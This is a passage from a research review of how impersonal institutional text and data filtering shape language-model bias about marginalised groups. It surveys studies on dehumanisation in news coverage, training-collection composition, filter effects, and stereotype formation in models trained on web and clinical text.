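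Other case files may be colder. The researchers chose this team's notes for their detail, which was the greatest available, and found that investigators' notes from the start of a case consisted more of perceived risks and first impressions. The researchers needed ethics approval to use the notes, which suggests that few such files reach public training data.

### Measuring dehumanisation in parts

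The clearest attempt to measure hostile language separately from depersonalised language uses journalism. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) takes four components of dehumanisation from social psychology: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with vermin. It looks for each in 93,977 paragraphs of *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. It also uses word2vec, trained on the newspaper's text for each year.

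Denial of agency is the component closest to depersonalisation, while negative evaluation, disgust and vermin concern hostility. To measure denial of agency, the researchers used a list of verbs sorted by how much control the subject has, so that someone who "searched" has high agency and someone who "waited" has low agency. They also took the 500 words nearest to a group's name in the word2vec model and averaged their ratings for dominance, which run from "powerful" down to "frail". For disgust, they measured how far the group's vector lay from the average vector of words expressing moral disgust. For vermin, they did the same with words such as "rats" and "cockroaches".

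| Component | What they measured | All LGBTQ terms, 1986–2015 | "Homosexual", 1986–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | Pleasantness of words in the paragraph | Improved | Improved, with no clear gain after 2000 |
| Negative evaluation | Writer's attitude implied by verbs | Improved | Worsened |
| Negative evaluation | Pleasantness of the nearest 500 words | Improved | Worsened slightly |
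| Denial of agency | Share of high-agency verbs | Agency fell | Agency fell faster |
| Denial of agency | Dominance of the nearest 500 words | Dominance rose | No clear change |
| Moral disgust | Closeness to words of disgust | Association weakened | No clear change |
| Vermin metaphor | Closeness to words for vermin | Association weakened | No clear change |

Attitudes to LGBTQ people improved on every measure of evaluation while the share of high-agency verbs fell. On this evidence, coverage can become kinder to a group while portraying it as more passive. One likely reason is that sympathetic reporters often write about harm. For example, one report said that Nigeria's gay men and lesbians "regularly face harassment", and "face" counts as a low-agency verb.

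The fall in agency is a tentative result, however. Agency also fell for "American", the comparison term, so part of the change may come from the newspaper's general style. Agency for LGBTQ terms as a whole did not change significantly in the last 15 years. The two measures of agency also give conflicting results.

Mendelsohn and colleagues asked online workers to judge the attitudes in paragraphs at the extremes of each vector-based measure. The workers' ratings supported the measures of pleasantness, disgust and vermin, but did not differ significantly between high-dominance and low-dominance paragraphs, perhaps because power over others is not the same as control over one's own life. These methods are therefore weakest at measuring denial of agency, the component that matters most for case files.

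Comparing "gay" with "homosexual" is useful because both words refer to much the same people, but "homosexual" has a clinical history. "Homosexual" scored worse than "gay" on all seven measures. In 2015, the words nearest to "homosexual" included "bestiality" and "pedophilia", while those nearest to "gay" included "couples" and "equality". This looks like evidence that a clinical label attracts worse associations than an everyday one.

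There are two other explanations, though. By 2013 the newspaper's rules limited "homosexual" to sexual activity, clinical orientation, quotations and paraphrases. A word used mainly in those contexts will pick up their associations, which is close to a register effect. "Homosexual" had also become rare, appearing in 208 paragraphs in 2014 compared with 3,669 for "gay", and van Loon and colleagues found that word2vec tends to place rare words near negative ones. Rarity cannot explain the whole difference, because the measures based on paragraphs and verbs also favour "gay" and do not use word2vec.

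A group's label can also have negative associations that don't reflect the writer's view. The words nearest to "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, which the researchers connect with coverage of the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student. When the online workers judged the attitudes in a paragraph, the gap between the extremes was widest for the attitudes of people mentioned in the text and narrowest for those of its author. In the same way, careful reporting on abuse in detention centres would link "detainee" with abuse.

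### The case for impersonal style

Van Leeuwen argues that bureaucracies use so much impersonal language because they rest on denying responsibility. This is plausible for a sentence like "Her benefits were stopped in March", but officials also have better reasons to write impersonally.

Privacy is one obvious reason to leave personal details out of institutional documents. Calling a man "Mr X" in a published ruling protects him if his asylum claim describes torture or his neighbours do not know about his illness. Saxena and colleagues removed names from the case notes before analysing them, even though they wanted to draw attention to the families' experiences. Keeping every parent's name and story intact would have made the notes more personal, but it would also have done much more harm.

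Impersonal style can also signal equal treatment. A judge who writes "the applicant" for both a banker and a homeless man gives neither the advantage of a sympathetic portrait. Personal detail can be unkind. One 1987 paragraph in the *New York Times* collection describes a transsexual client as a prostitute and drug addict who was presumably spreading AIDS. The paragraph presents an individual who acts, but it is far more damaging than "the client" would have been.

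Treating everyone alike has its own drawbacks. A manager at the child-welfare agency confirmed that the state used to send all parents to the same set of services, whatever their problem. Uniform wording could similarly hide that nobody had looked closely at the person.

Writers also use impersonal style for people who are not marginalised. In the Sydney article, the author always referred to the government and the experts by their functions, and never referred to himself as a person outside his byline. Van Leeuwen compares two Australian newspapers' same-day reports on children drowning in backyard pools. The *Sydney Morning Herald* gave national statistics and quoted a minister. The *Daily Telegraph* named a two-year-old boy and quoted his mother. The *Herald* presented the children as statistics, even though they did not belong to a despised group.

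The consequences may still be unequal. The article used the functional label "Prime Minister" for Bob Hawke, but it also included his name and opinions. The only immigrant, or child of immigrants, it named was a presidential candidate in Peru. A minister who is "the respondent" in a court ruling also appears in interviews, profiles and perhaps a memoir. Impersonal style seems more likely to matter for people who rarely appear elsewhere in a model's training data.

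## Whose writing reaches the training data

How often marginalised people appear in training data outside official documents depends on what developers collect and what they discard. The most useful figure would be the proportion of passages mentioning a group, such as detainees, that come from institutions and the proportion that come from members of the group. Nobody appears to have measured this for any marginalised group. Researchers have measured related things, such as how much official text a collection contains and whose web pages the filters remove.

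### A training collection with published figures

The best-documented case is the Common Pile, a collection of about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) give the size of each of its 30 sources in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, called Comma, on a filtered and reweighted version of the collection.

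Five of the sources are governmental or legal. They include 6.7 million court cases, mostly decisions by US federal and state courts. The shares below are calculated from the published sizes.

| Source | Raw collection | After filtering | Training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 13.3% | 36.0% | 4.1% |
| US court cases | 1.0% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| US federal publications | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| UK parliamentary records | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
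| US regulatory documents | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All five | 15.5% | 42.9% | 8.5% |
| All except patents | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.4% |

The bottom row matters most here because patents describe inventions. Its share rises to 7.0% mainly because filtering removed about 95% of the computer code, which had been the largest source. The share then falls to 4.4% because the developers chose how often to repeat each source. They trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to sources whose models scored well on tests of knowledge and common sense. They assumed the smaller sources were good and repeated them six times. As a result, parliamentary records have six times the share of federal publications, despite taking up much less disk space. The developers ended training with a short stage on sources they considered high-quality, which included none of these five.

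For the word "detainee", the share of its occurrences that come from official documents matters more than those documents' 4.4% share of the mix. If the word were 22 times as frequent in official documents as in the rest of the mix, relative to length, they would supply half of its occurrences, and at 100 times as frequent, 82%. (The invented figures for "detainee" in the earlier worked example imply a ratio of 81.) The ratio for "homeless", a common word in news and conversation, is presumably much lower. The Common Pile is public, so somebody could count these occurrences source by source.

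The official text in the training mix also differs from the file on Detainee 4471. It consists of published judgments, debates and regulations, and none of the 30 sources is a collection of police files, hospital records or social workers' notes. Psychiatric patients may appear more often in medical research. Two large sources of academic papers make up 31% of the training mix, and medicine is the largest field in the bigger one. Journal articles also often present patients as cases and numbers, though they are not institutional text in the sense used here.

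The collection contains little personal writing. Online discussion makes up a fifth of the mix, but it comes from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, comments on software projects, and chat logs from the Ubuntu operating system's community. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the collection has few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

Copyright law explains part of this imbalance. Anything US federal employees write as part of their job is in the public domain. A former prisoner's blog is under copyright, so the Common Pile could include it only if its author had granted an open licence. Collections without this restriction probably contain a smaller share of official text and much more personal writing. Developers also have a practical reason not to rely on government documents. KL3M, a collection with even stricter licensing rules, consists almost entirely of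 them, and in a controlled comparison a small model trained on it averaged 36.2 across seven tests. The same model averaged 40.8 when trained on the Comma mix and 43.7 when trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web text.

The 4.4% therefore describes only one unusual collection, and it leaves out any official writing on ordinary web pages. Commercial laboratories do not publish comparable figures. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter their training text. They found no mention of filtering harmful content in the reports they read on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reviewed the main sources of training text and concluded that people in relatively powerful social positions write a disproportionate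 amount of it.

### What filters remove, and from whom

Developers usually filter web text before training on it. A *quality filter* often scores each page by its resemblance to a reference such as Wikipedia and discards pages that score low. A *harm filter* removes text that contains words from a list or that a classifier labels as toxic. Both filters could change the balance between official and personal writing.

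*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters for training data and found that all of them favoured individuals over organisations overall. The researchers had expected the opposite, as one might, since institutions have editors. Developers had used the filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, for models such as GPT-3 and the first LLaMA. The researchers applied them to 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creator, collected from web crawls between 2020 and 2023. Organisations ran about three quarters of these sites. One set of rules, from a model called Gopher, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared pages on the same topic.

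This is weak evidence that filters reduce the share of official text. Many of the organisations were businesses, and the most heavily filtered topics included product pages from online shops. The Gopher rules removed 19% of legal pages, one of the lowest rates for any topic, compared with 47% of pages on women's fashion. The results for personal writing were mixed. The Gopher rules also removed relatively few blogs, but three of the other quality filters removed 16–21% of blogs when set to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages.

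Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower on five of the quality filters. Lucy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with high-school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. This evidence doesn't cover people without a website, who presumably include most detainees.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven harm filters on web pages from August 2024. They found mentions of named people, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata (a public database linked to Wikipedia), and counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

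| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4, a web collection | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
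| Quality, by likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, by likeness to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed little, but they mostly removed more from women than from men. Sexual words triggered the C4 list most often, and pornographic actor was the occupation these filters removed most among Western women. The HateBase list removed the largest share from post-colonial women. Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", so it may well remove histories of slavery along with racist abuse.

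Quality filters removed far more text than harm filters did, and more of it mentioned men. They were a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based one kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those the harm filters had flagged.

These percentages cover only people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry. They would exclude a man called "Mr X" in a ruling, as well as passages about homeless people in general. A filter might treat such passages quite differently.

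In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring what a marginalised group writes. They searched 12 open collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans use. A classifier found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and in 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. These rates are uncertain because the classifier was trained on tweets. Annotators checked texts it had flagged in C4 and found features of the variety in fewer than half.

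Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the variety of English associated with white Americans. Most of the filters were relatively unlikely to remove transcripts of natural conversation, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The same is probably true for detainees' writing, because unpublished letters never reach the filters.

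### Text by a group and text about it

Text that looks like a group's own writing may come from somebody else. Three native speakers of African American Language, all trained in linguistics, judged texts from C4. They thought 51% of the texts that contained features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not look like human writing. Others came from companies that had adopted the style for their social media accounts.

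Conversely, people often write without mentioning the groups they belong to. *Reporting bias* is the tendency to leave out what seems obvious and mention what departs from the norm. "Green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", although most people think of bananas as yellow. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) looked for the same habit in descriptions of people, using 20 billion words of online news. Of every 1,000 uses of "woman", about 16 came directly after "Black" and 5 after "white", although white people far outnumber Black people in the United States. The figures for "man" were 13 and 5.

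Reporting bias probably has a large effect on the words for people in institutions. Officials have to record that someone is a detainee, but the letter from Samir's sister never used the word. If a homeless woman asks an online forum how to fix her phone, nothing in the post connects it with the word "homeless". A training collection could contain a lot of writing by homeless people, and the word could still appear mainly in text about shelters, benefits and complaints from neighbours.

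Some evidence suggests that models pick up reporting bias. MARB is a set of 28,500 sentences from the web that mention "a person", "a woman" or "a man". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez inserted descriptors such as "Asian" or "bisexual" and measured how much less predictable each sentence became. They tested race on three older models, including BERT, and sexuality and gender identity on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Every descriptor made the sentences less predictable, but the effect was generally smaller for sentences about women, and the difference was especially large for "Asian woman". The models therefore generally treated a mention of race or sexuality as more likely when the sentence was about a woman, much as the news corpus would suggest for race.

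The evidence on marginalised identities themselves is less clear. "Black" and "white" were both more expected than the other racial terms, and the models treated "transgender" and "cisgender" much alike. "Asexual" was more expected than its opposite, "allosexual", but "allosexual" is a rare word, which could explain the difference. MARB also has descriptors for disability, which these experiments did not use.

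### Whether models sound like members or outsiders

If outsiders write much of the text that names a group, a model that imitates a member might sound like an outsider. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. They then asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer the same questions from the perspective of each identity. They used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders'.

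One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the figures were 27 and 32 out of 48. The pattern was most consistent for these two groups. For instance, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a visually impaired person, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The pattern did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

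White people, who are not a marginalised group, had the highest count on the question about life in America, at 23 out of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people seldom mention their own race, so text that describes someone as white often comes from others. Non-binary and visually impaired people may have the same problem for a different reason, since outsiders discuss them so often. On this account, the problem depends on who uses a group's name, which is related to power but not the same thing.

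A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a distinctive name, such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. A person's name is more likely than a racial label to appear alongside text that person wrote, as in the earlier contrast between "Samir" and "detainee". No name identifies someone as blind, non-binary or detained, so this substitution would not work for those groups.

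The study measured outputs, so it cannot show which documents produced the outsiders' perspective. The models it tested are also several generations old. Wang and colleagues argue that newer models will have the same problem as long as developers train them to predict online text, but there seems to be no direct replication with current models.

Wang and colleagues also found that models' answers varied less than those of real group members. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found in five models that this flattening was especially likely in portrayals of marginalised gender and racial groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. The two findings are compatible, because if a model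 gives nearly every conservative the same answer, it flattens conservatives as a group and also makes politics appear to explain more than it does.

In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people predicted the judgments of their own gender better than those of the other, and the gap was widest when women predicted men's judgments. The errors of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, were fairly stable across both genders. A model may therefore predict a group's judgments more consistently than a human outsider does. But men and women both write a great deal, so this may not hold for people who seldom publish.

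Even where a model misrepresents a group, official documents may not be the cause. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) compared Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral) wrote in the role of disabled people. The real posts often described serious difficulties and strongly negative emotions. The models' posts were much too cheerful, and gave less space to careers and entertainment than posts the same models wrote as people in general. Bombieri and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove bias may have overcorrected. Case files are not usually this optimistic, so a gap between a model's answers and a group's own words is not enough to show that the model learned from institutional text.

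## What training experiments show about the link from text to bias

To find out which training documents cause a bias, researchers can compare a model with its training text or train several models on different text. Both methods need open data, which commercial laboratories rarely provide, so most of the models in these experiments are small.

### Whether stereotypes follow word associations

Yahia and colleagues scored their snapshots on two standard tests. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences covering nine named kinds of bias, including disability and socioeconomic status, and a few others. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 items about race, gender, religion and profession. A model's score is the percentage of items in which it gives the stereotyped sentence a higher length-adjusted probability than its counterpart. In principle, 50% means no overall preference.

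On CrowS-Pairs, OLMo 2 1B scored 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 10,000 of its 1.9 million steps and 58.1% at step 130,000. It ended pre-training at 59.7% and still scored 59.7% after post-training.

The scores for separate categories cast doubt on the 50% mark. Before training, the model scored only 21% on religious stereotypes. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so this score probably reflects how the sentences split into tokens rather than anything learned about religion. By the end of pre-training, the score had risen to 43%. That looks like a mild preference against religious stereotypes, but the model had moved a long way towards them. The change during pre-training therefore seems more informative than the final score. Disability and socioeconomic status, the categories closest to the subject matter of case files, had two of the largest rises, from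 52% to 75% and from 47% to 71%. However, only 65 of the pairs concern disability.

To link these preferences to the training text, Yahia and colleagues compared PMI values for the words that make each sentence stereotyped or not. For the pair of sentences saying Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, they counted how often each adjective appeared within 40 words of "Italy". They subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy", so a positive result means the text favours the stereotype. For OLMo, they used counts from a random sample of web text in its training collection. For Pythia 1B, an older open model, they used counts from roughly the first 21 billion tokens of its training.

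Word frequency and sentence length could produce a misleading match between the text and the model. A model may prefer "lazy" simply because it is a commoner word than "diligent". The researchers therefore controlled for four quantities:

- how common the words shared by both sentences are
- the difference in frequency between the words that differ
- the combined frequency of those words
- the difference in length between the sentences.

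They ranked all the test items by PMI difference, by the model's preference and by each of these four quantities. They then used regression to predict each of the first two rankings from the other four, and correlated the two sets of errors. This partial Spearman correlation is positive if the model tends to favour the stereotype more than frequency and length would predict in the same items where the text does.

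The correlation appeared by step 2,000 of training and held on both tests and in both models. It was positive for most kinds of bias, so no single category explains it. At step 2,000, however, OLMo chose the stereotyped sentence in only 47.7% of CrowS-Pairs items. The correlation concerns how a model's preference for stereotypes varies from item to item, so it can be strong or weak at any overall level of bias.

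It also cannot show that the counted word pairs caused the preference. The model could learn a widely held stereotype about refugees from jokes, plots and arguments that never put "refugee" near "burden". The few passages that contain both words would then only indicate how widespread the stereotype is. A count also includes "refugees are not a burden" as evidence of the association. Researchers have to change the text and train the model again to establish a cause.

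Yahia and colleagues offer the timing as further support, since models acquired stereotypes while they were learning to predict language in general. Across OLMo's pre-training snapshots, the CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.96 with a word-prediction test. This is weaker support than it looks, because both scores climb steeply and then flatten, and any two curves with that shape correlate strongly.

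### How much depends on chance and how much on the data

Before training starts, a random number called a *seed* sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Yahia and colleagues tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seed. They also tested 25 models of about a billion parameters each, which varied only in their mixture of training data, or *recipe*.

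| Test | Items | Ten seeds | 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1,677 | 48.8–52.8% | 52.0–59.8% |
| Race | 508 | 45.3–52.0% | 50.8–59.1% |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 59.0–63.7% | 62.6–72.6% |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 45.8–65.3% | 56.9–72.2% |
| Disability | 65 | 64.6–76.9% | 67.7–83.1% |
| StereoSet, overall | 2,106 | 56.6–59.5% | 59.4–63.7% |

Changing only the seed moved the score for physical appearance by as much as 19.44 percentage points, or only 14 of the 72 pairs. The researchers observed a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, the same as if every model had decided each pair by tossing a coin. A test about detainees would probably be just as short, so a ten-point difference between a model trained with case files and one trained without them could be due to chance.

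Yahia and colleagues tested only one seed for each data recipe, so the same problem applies there. Changing the recipe moved the overall scores somewhat more than changing the seed did, but not in a consistent direction. Dolma and DCLM are large collections of training text. On StereoSet, the model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0% and the one trained only on DCLM scored 61.9%. The model trained on a mixture with three quarters DCLM scored 63.5%, higher than either, and the one trained on an equal mixture scored 61.4%.

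Filtering was just as unpredictable. Keeping only the top tenth of pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a recipe depends on the collection and the kind of bias. Some of this variation may be noise, since several of the changes are no larger than the differences between random seeds.

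One filter lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by more than the four-point range across seeds. The score fell from 59.2% to 52.0% when the developers kept only the 3% of DCLM pages that a classifier rated as most educational. Educational pages differ from other web pages in style, so the drop could mean that register matters. But they also differ in topic, and the StereoSet score fell by only two points. None of the 25 recipes was designed to vary the amount of official text.

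### Where models depart from their data

If models only copied the associations in their training text, word counts would be enough to predict their bias. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues tested this for gender and occupation in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024). They searched Dolma for 220 occupations, took up to 100,000 documents for each, and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then used three versions of OLMo 7B to generate more than three million texts about people in these jobs: the base model and two versions with different amounts of post-training.

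Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. The base model reproduced this pattern closely but exaggerated it. On average, the share of its texts that were about women was 8.5 percentage points lower than the female share in the data. For the first post-trained version, the share was 10.5 points higher than in the data, and for the second, OLMo 7B Instruct, it was 27.1 points higher.

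The base model's exaggeration may come partly from how the researchers counted. They discarded any of the model's texts that contained both male and female words. Suppose 30% of the gendered words for some job are female, and each text contains two gendered words chosen independently. Then 9% of the texts will be all female and 49% all male, so all-female texts will make up only 16% of those that remain. Real texts are usually about one person, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would run in the same direction as the reported effect.

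The rise after post-training is too large to explain in this way, but some of it may be due to the prompts. The base model received unfinished sentences such as "The plumber works", while the other two models received requests to describe a particular person. The post-training data were also less skewed than Dolma, with 39% female words in the set used for the first version.

Even then, the increase was uneven. In OLMo 7B Instruct, women's share rose by 52 points for life and social scientists but by only 7 points for installation and repair workers. The small rise is surprising because installation and repair was one of the sectors where female words were in the majority in the post-training set. The first post-trained version wrote about women in these jobs even less often than the Dolma data would predict, so counting words in the post-training data would have led to the wrong prediction.

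These results seem to conflict with those of Yahia and colleagues, who found stable scores after post-training, possibly because Yahia's team measured the probability of fixed sentences, while Thaler and colleagues measured what models write on request. Post-training could teach a model to choose female characters without changing its other associations much. The two studies also used different generations of OLMo, so this explanation is only a guess.

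Health research has also compared associations in training text with real disease rates. The 2024 study *Cross-Care*, which Thaler and colleagues cite as a predecessor, examined disease associations in part of a training collection. A related study, *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), searched RedPajama, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, for 18 diseases and counted the racial and gender terms within a 100-word window around each mention. It then compared the proportions with the actual distribution of each disease in the United States, and with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to invent a case.

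Of the racial terms near diseases in the text, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population. Black people were over-represented relative to real prevalence for every disease except hepatitis B. GPT-4 exaggerated the over-representation, most of all for conditions such as hypertension, lupus and HIV. Hispanic terms were too rare near tuberculosis in the text, but GPT-4 made too many of its tuberculosis patients Hispanic.

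Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model might connect a group with a disease through an intermediate idea such as poverty. If so, a model could associate asylum seekers with danger because the text links them with detention and detention with danger, even if few passages mention asylum seekers and danger together. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for it. "Black" also often refers to a colour. Some of the excess is probably reporting bias.

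### Models trained on medical text

The studies most relevant to institutional text come from medicine. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took SciBERT, an older model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on clinical notes written in a US hospital's intensive care unit between 2001 and 2012. The full database holds about two million notes on more than 46,000 patients. The notes are institutional documents in the strict sense, written in a clipped shorthand where "pt" means patient and "hx" means history.

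The researchers then blanked out the gender in sentences such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction" and scored how strongly the model favoured male and female words. The score is meant to adjust for how likely those words are in general. The table shows the male score minus the female score, so a positive number means the model favours male words. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

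| Topic | Men among patients with this label | Gap before hospital notes | Gap after hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86* |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13* | 0.62* |
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54* |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07* |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84* |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72* |
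| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25* | 0.35* |

Before training on the notes, the model had a significant gap on two of the eight topics, both leaning towards women. After training, seven topics had one, all leaning towards men. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to the model learning from notes in which most patients were male.

That explanation fits the general direction but not the details. Men made up about 56% of the patients in the study's main prediction tasks, so a figure of 56.3% for diabetes suggests almost no special link between diabetes and men, yet the model developed one of its largest gaps for diabetes. Mental illness fits the explanation even less well, because most patients with that label were women and the model still moved towards men. Either the model learned something from the wording of the notes that patient counts don't capture, or the score does not fully remove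 the general preference for male words.

The significance tests also warrant some caution. Many of the 18,000 test sentences for heart disease differed only in the patient's age or the abbreviation for the illness. With so many near-copies, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of institutional style. Moving from scientific papers to hospital notes changed the topics, the style and the people described at the same time, and both kinds of writing are impersonal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate the sources of bias.

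The paper's most disturbing example comes from SciBERT before it was trained on any hospital notes. The prompt, adapted from a real note, described a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and left a blank for where the patient went next. The model filled the blank with hospital for white patients and prison for Black patients. This is only one sentence, but the hospital's case notes cannot have caused the difference.

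Zhang and colleagues then used the new model for 57 prediction tasks, such as identifying patients with kidney failure, and compared the share of true cases it found in each group. For patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, this share differed significantly in 20 tasks and was lower in 16 of those. They did not run the same tasks with the original SciBERT, so the notes may not have caused these differences.

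Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained nine models from scratch, using three designs (GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral) and three collections of text. One collection was HC4, a healthcare corpus they had assembled, and the others were the general web collections SlimPajama and FineWeb. The models were small, with 124 to 179 million parameters, and each was trained on 89 billion tokens.

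HC4 consists almost entirely of research articles and abstracts rather than medical records. Clinical guidelines, the only part that resembles official writing, supply about 0.03% of its tokens. The study therefore concerns scientific prose about patients, which is often depersonalised, and provides little evidence about case files.

To test for bias, the researchers took exam questions about patients in pain and had GPT-4o write versions that specified the patient's ethnicity, gender or age. They checked which drugs became significantly more or less probable than in a version without that detail. A group's score is the number of drugs that became more probable minus the number that became less probable.

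Models trained on HC4 tended to prescribe more painkillers when the patient was Native American or Middle Eastern, and fewer opioids when the patient was elderly. Models trained on web text tended to prescribe fewer opioids to patients described as Asian, Black or white. Because this also happened with white patients, some of the effect may come from mentioning ethnicity at all. Model design also mattered. The Llama model trained on FineWeb went against the general trend for web text and prescribed more opioids to every ethnic group except Asian patients.

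In a separate test of tone, the researchers gave the models the opening words of Wikipedia articles about people and classified the continuations as positive, neutral or negative. The HC4 models generally produced more neutral text about ethnic groups than Wikipedia itself, and their tone showed no significant shift for either gender. Yet these same models had the strongest tendency to over-prescribe by ethnicity. A model trained on impersonal prose can apparently write about everyone in an even tone and still treat groups differently, which a test for hostile language alone would miss.

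As with the hospital notes, the collections differ in topic, style and population all at once. Maslenkova and colleagues also trained a separate tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for each collection, and only one model for each combination of design and data. Because seeds can change a score so much, differences between individual models are weak evidence. Patterns that recur across all three designs are more reliable.

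### Rewriting text and deleting it

Researchers can change one feature of a training collection and leave most of the rest alone. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, did this with a compact model that learns from 100 million words, including transcripts of speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia. One training run takes about 30 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, compared with over 500 for BERT, a widely used model from 2018. The researchers measured bias by averaging the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

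About 3.4% of the sentences in the collection were toxic or hateful. In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B rewrote these sentences in inoffensive language while preserving their meaning. A model trained on the rewritten collection was only slightly less biased. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the toxic sentences, and bias fell significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have this effect, so the loss of text alone cannot explain the drop.

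This is the closest published approach to varying style while keeping the facts. A natural reading is that content matters more than tone. A polite version of a sentence that links a group with crime still makes that link, and the words still appear together. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may instead have introduced its own style and biases into the collection. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

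The experiment leaves open how much rewriting case files would achieve. Removing insults leaves most of the vocabulary around a group in place, whereas rewriting a transfer order as a personal account would replace much of it, along with the grammar and the names of the people involved. The experiment also altered only a small part of the collection, and none of its measurements focused on one particular group.

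Changing who appears in a sentence seemed to work better. When the researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, the model became clearly less biased. Adding the same number of random duplicates had only a small effect. The result held across several seeds. Another method, randomly swapping references to race and gender throughout the collection, reduced bias further without harming the model's performance. Both methods directly change the co-occurrence counts, so the results fit the theory that models learn bias from those counts.

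The equivalent for institutional text would be to swap "detainee" with "resident" in half of all documents. This would weaken the association between detainees and official vocabulary but also fill the collection with false statements, such as that residents are awaiting deportation. Swapping names is much less precise for a group defined by its legal status than it is for gender.

### The missing experiment

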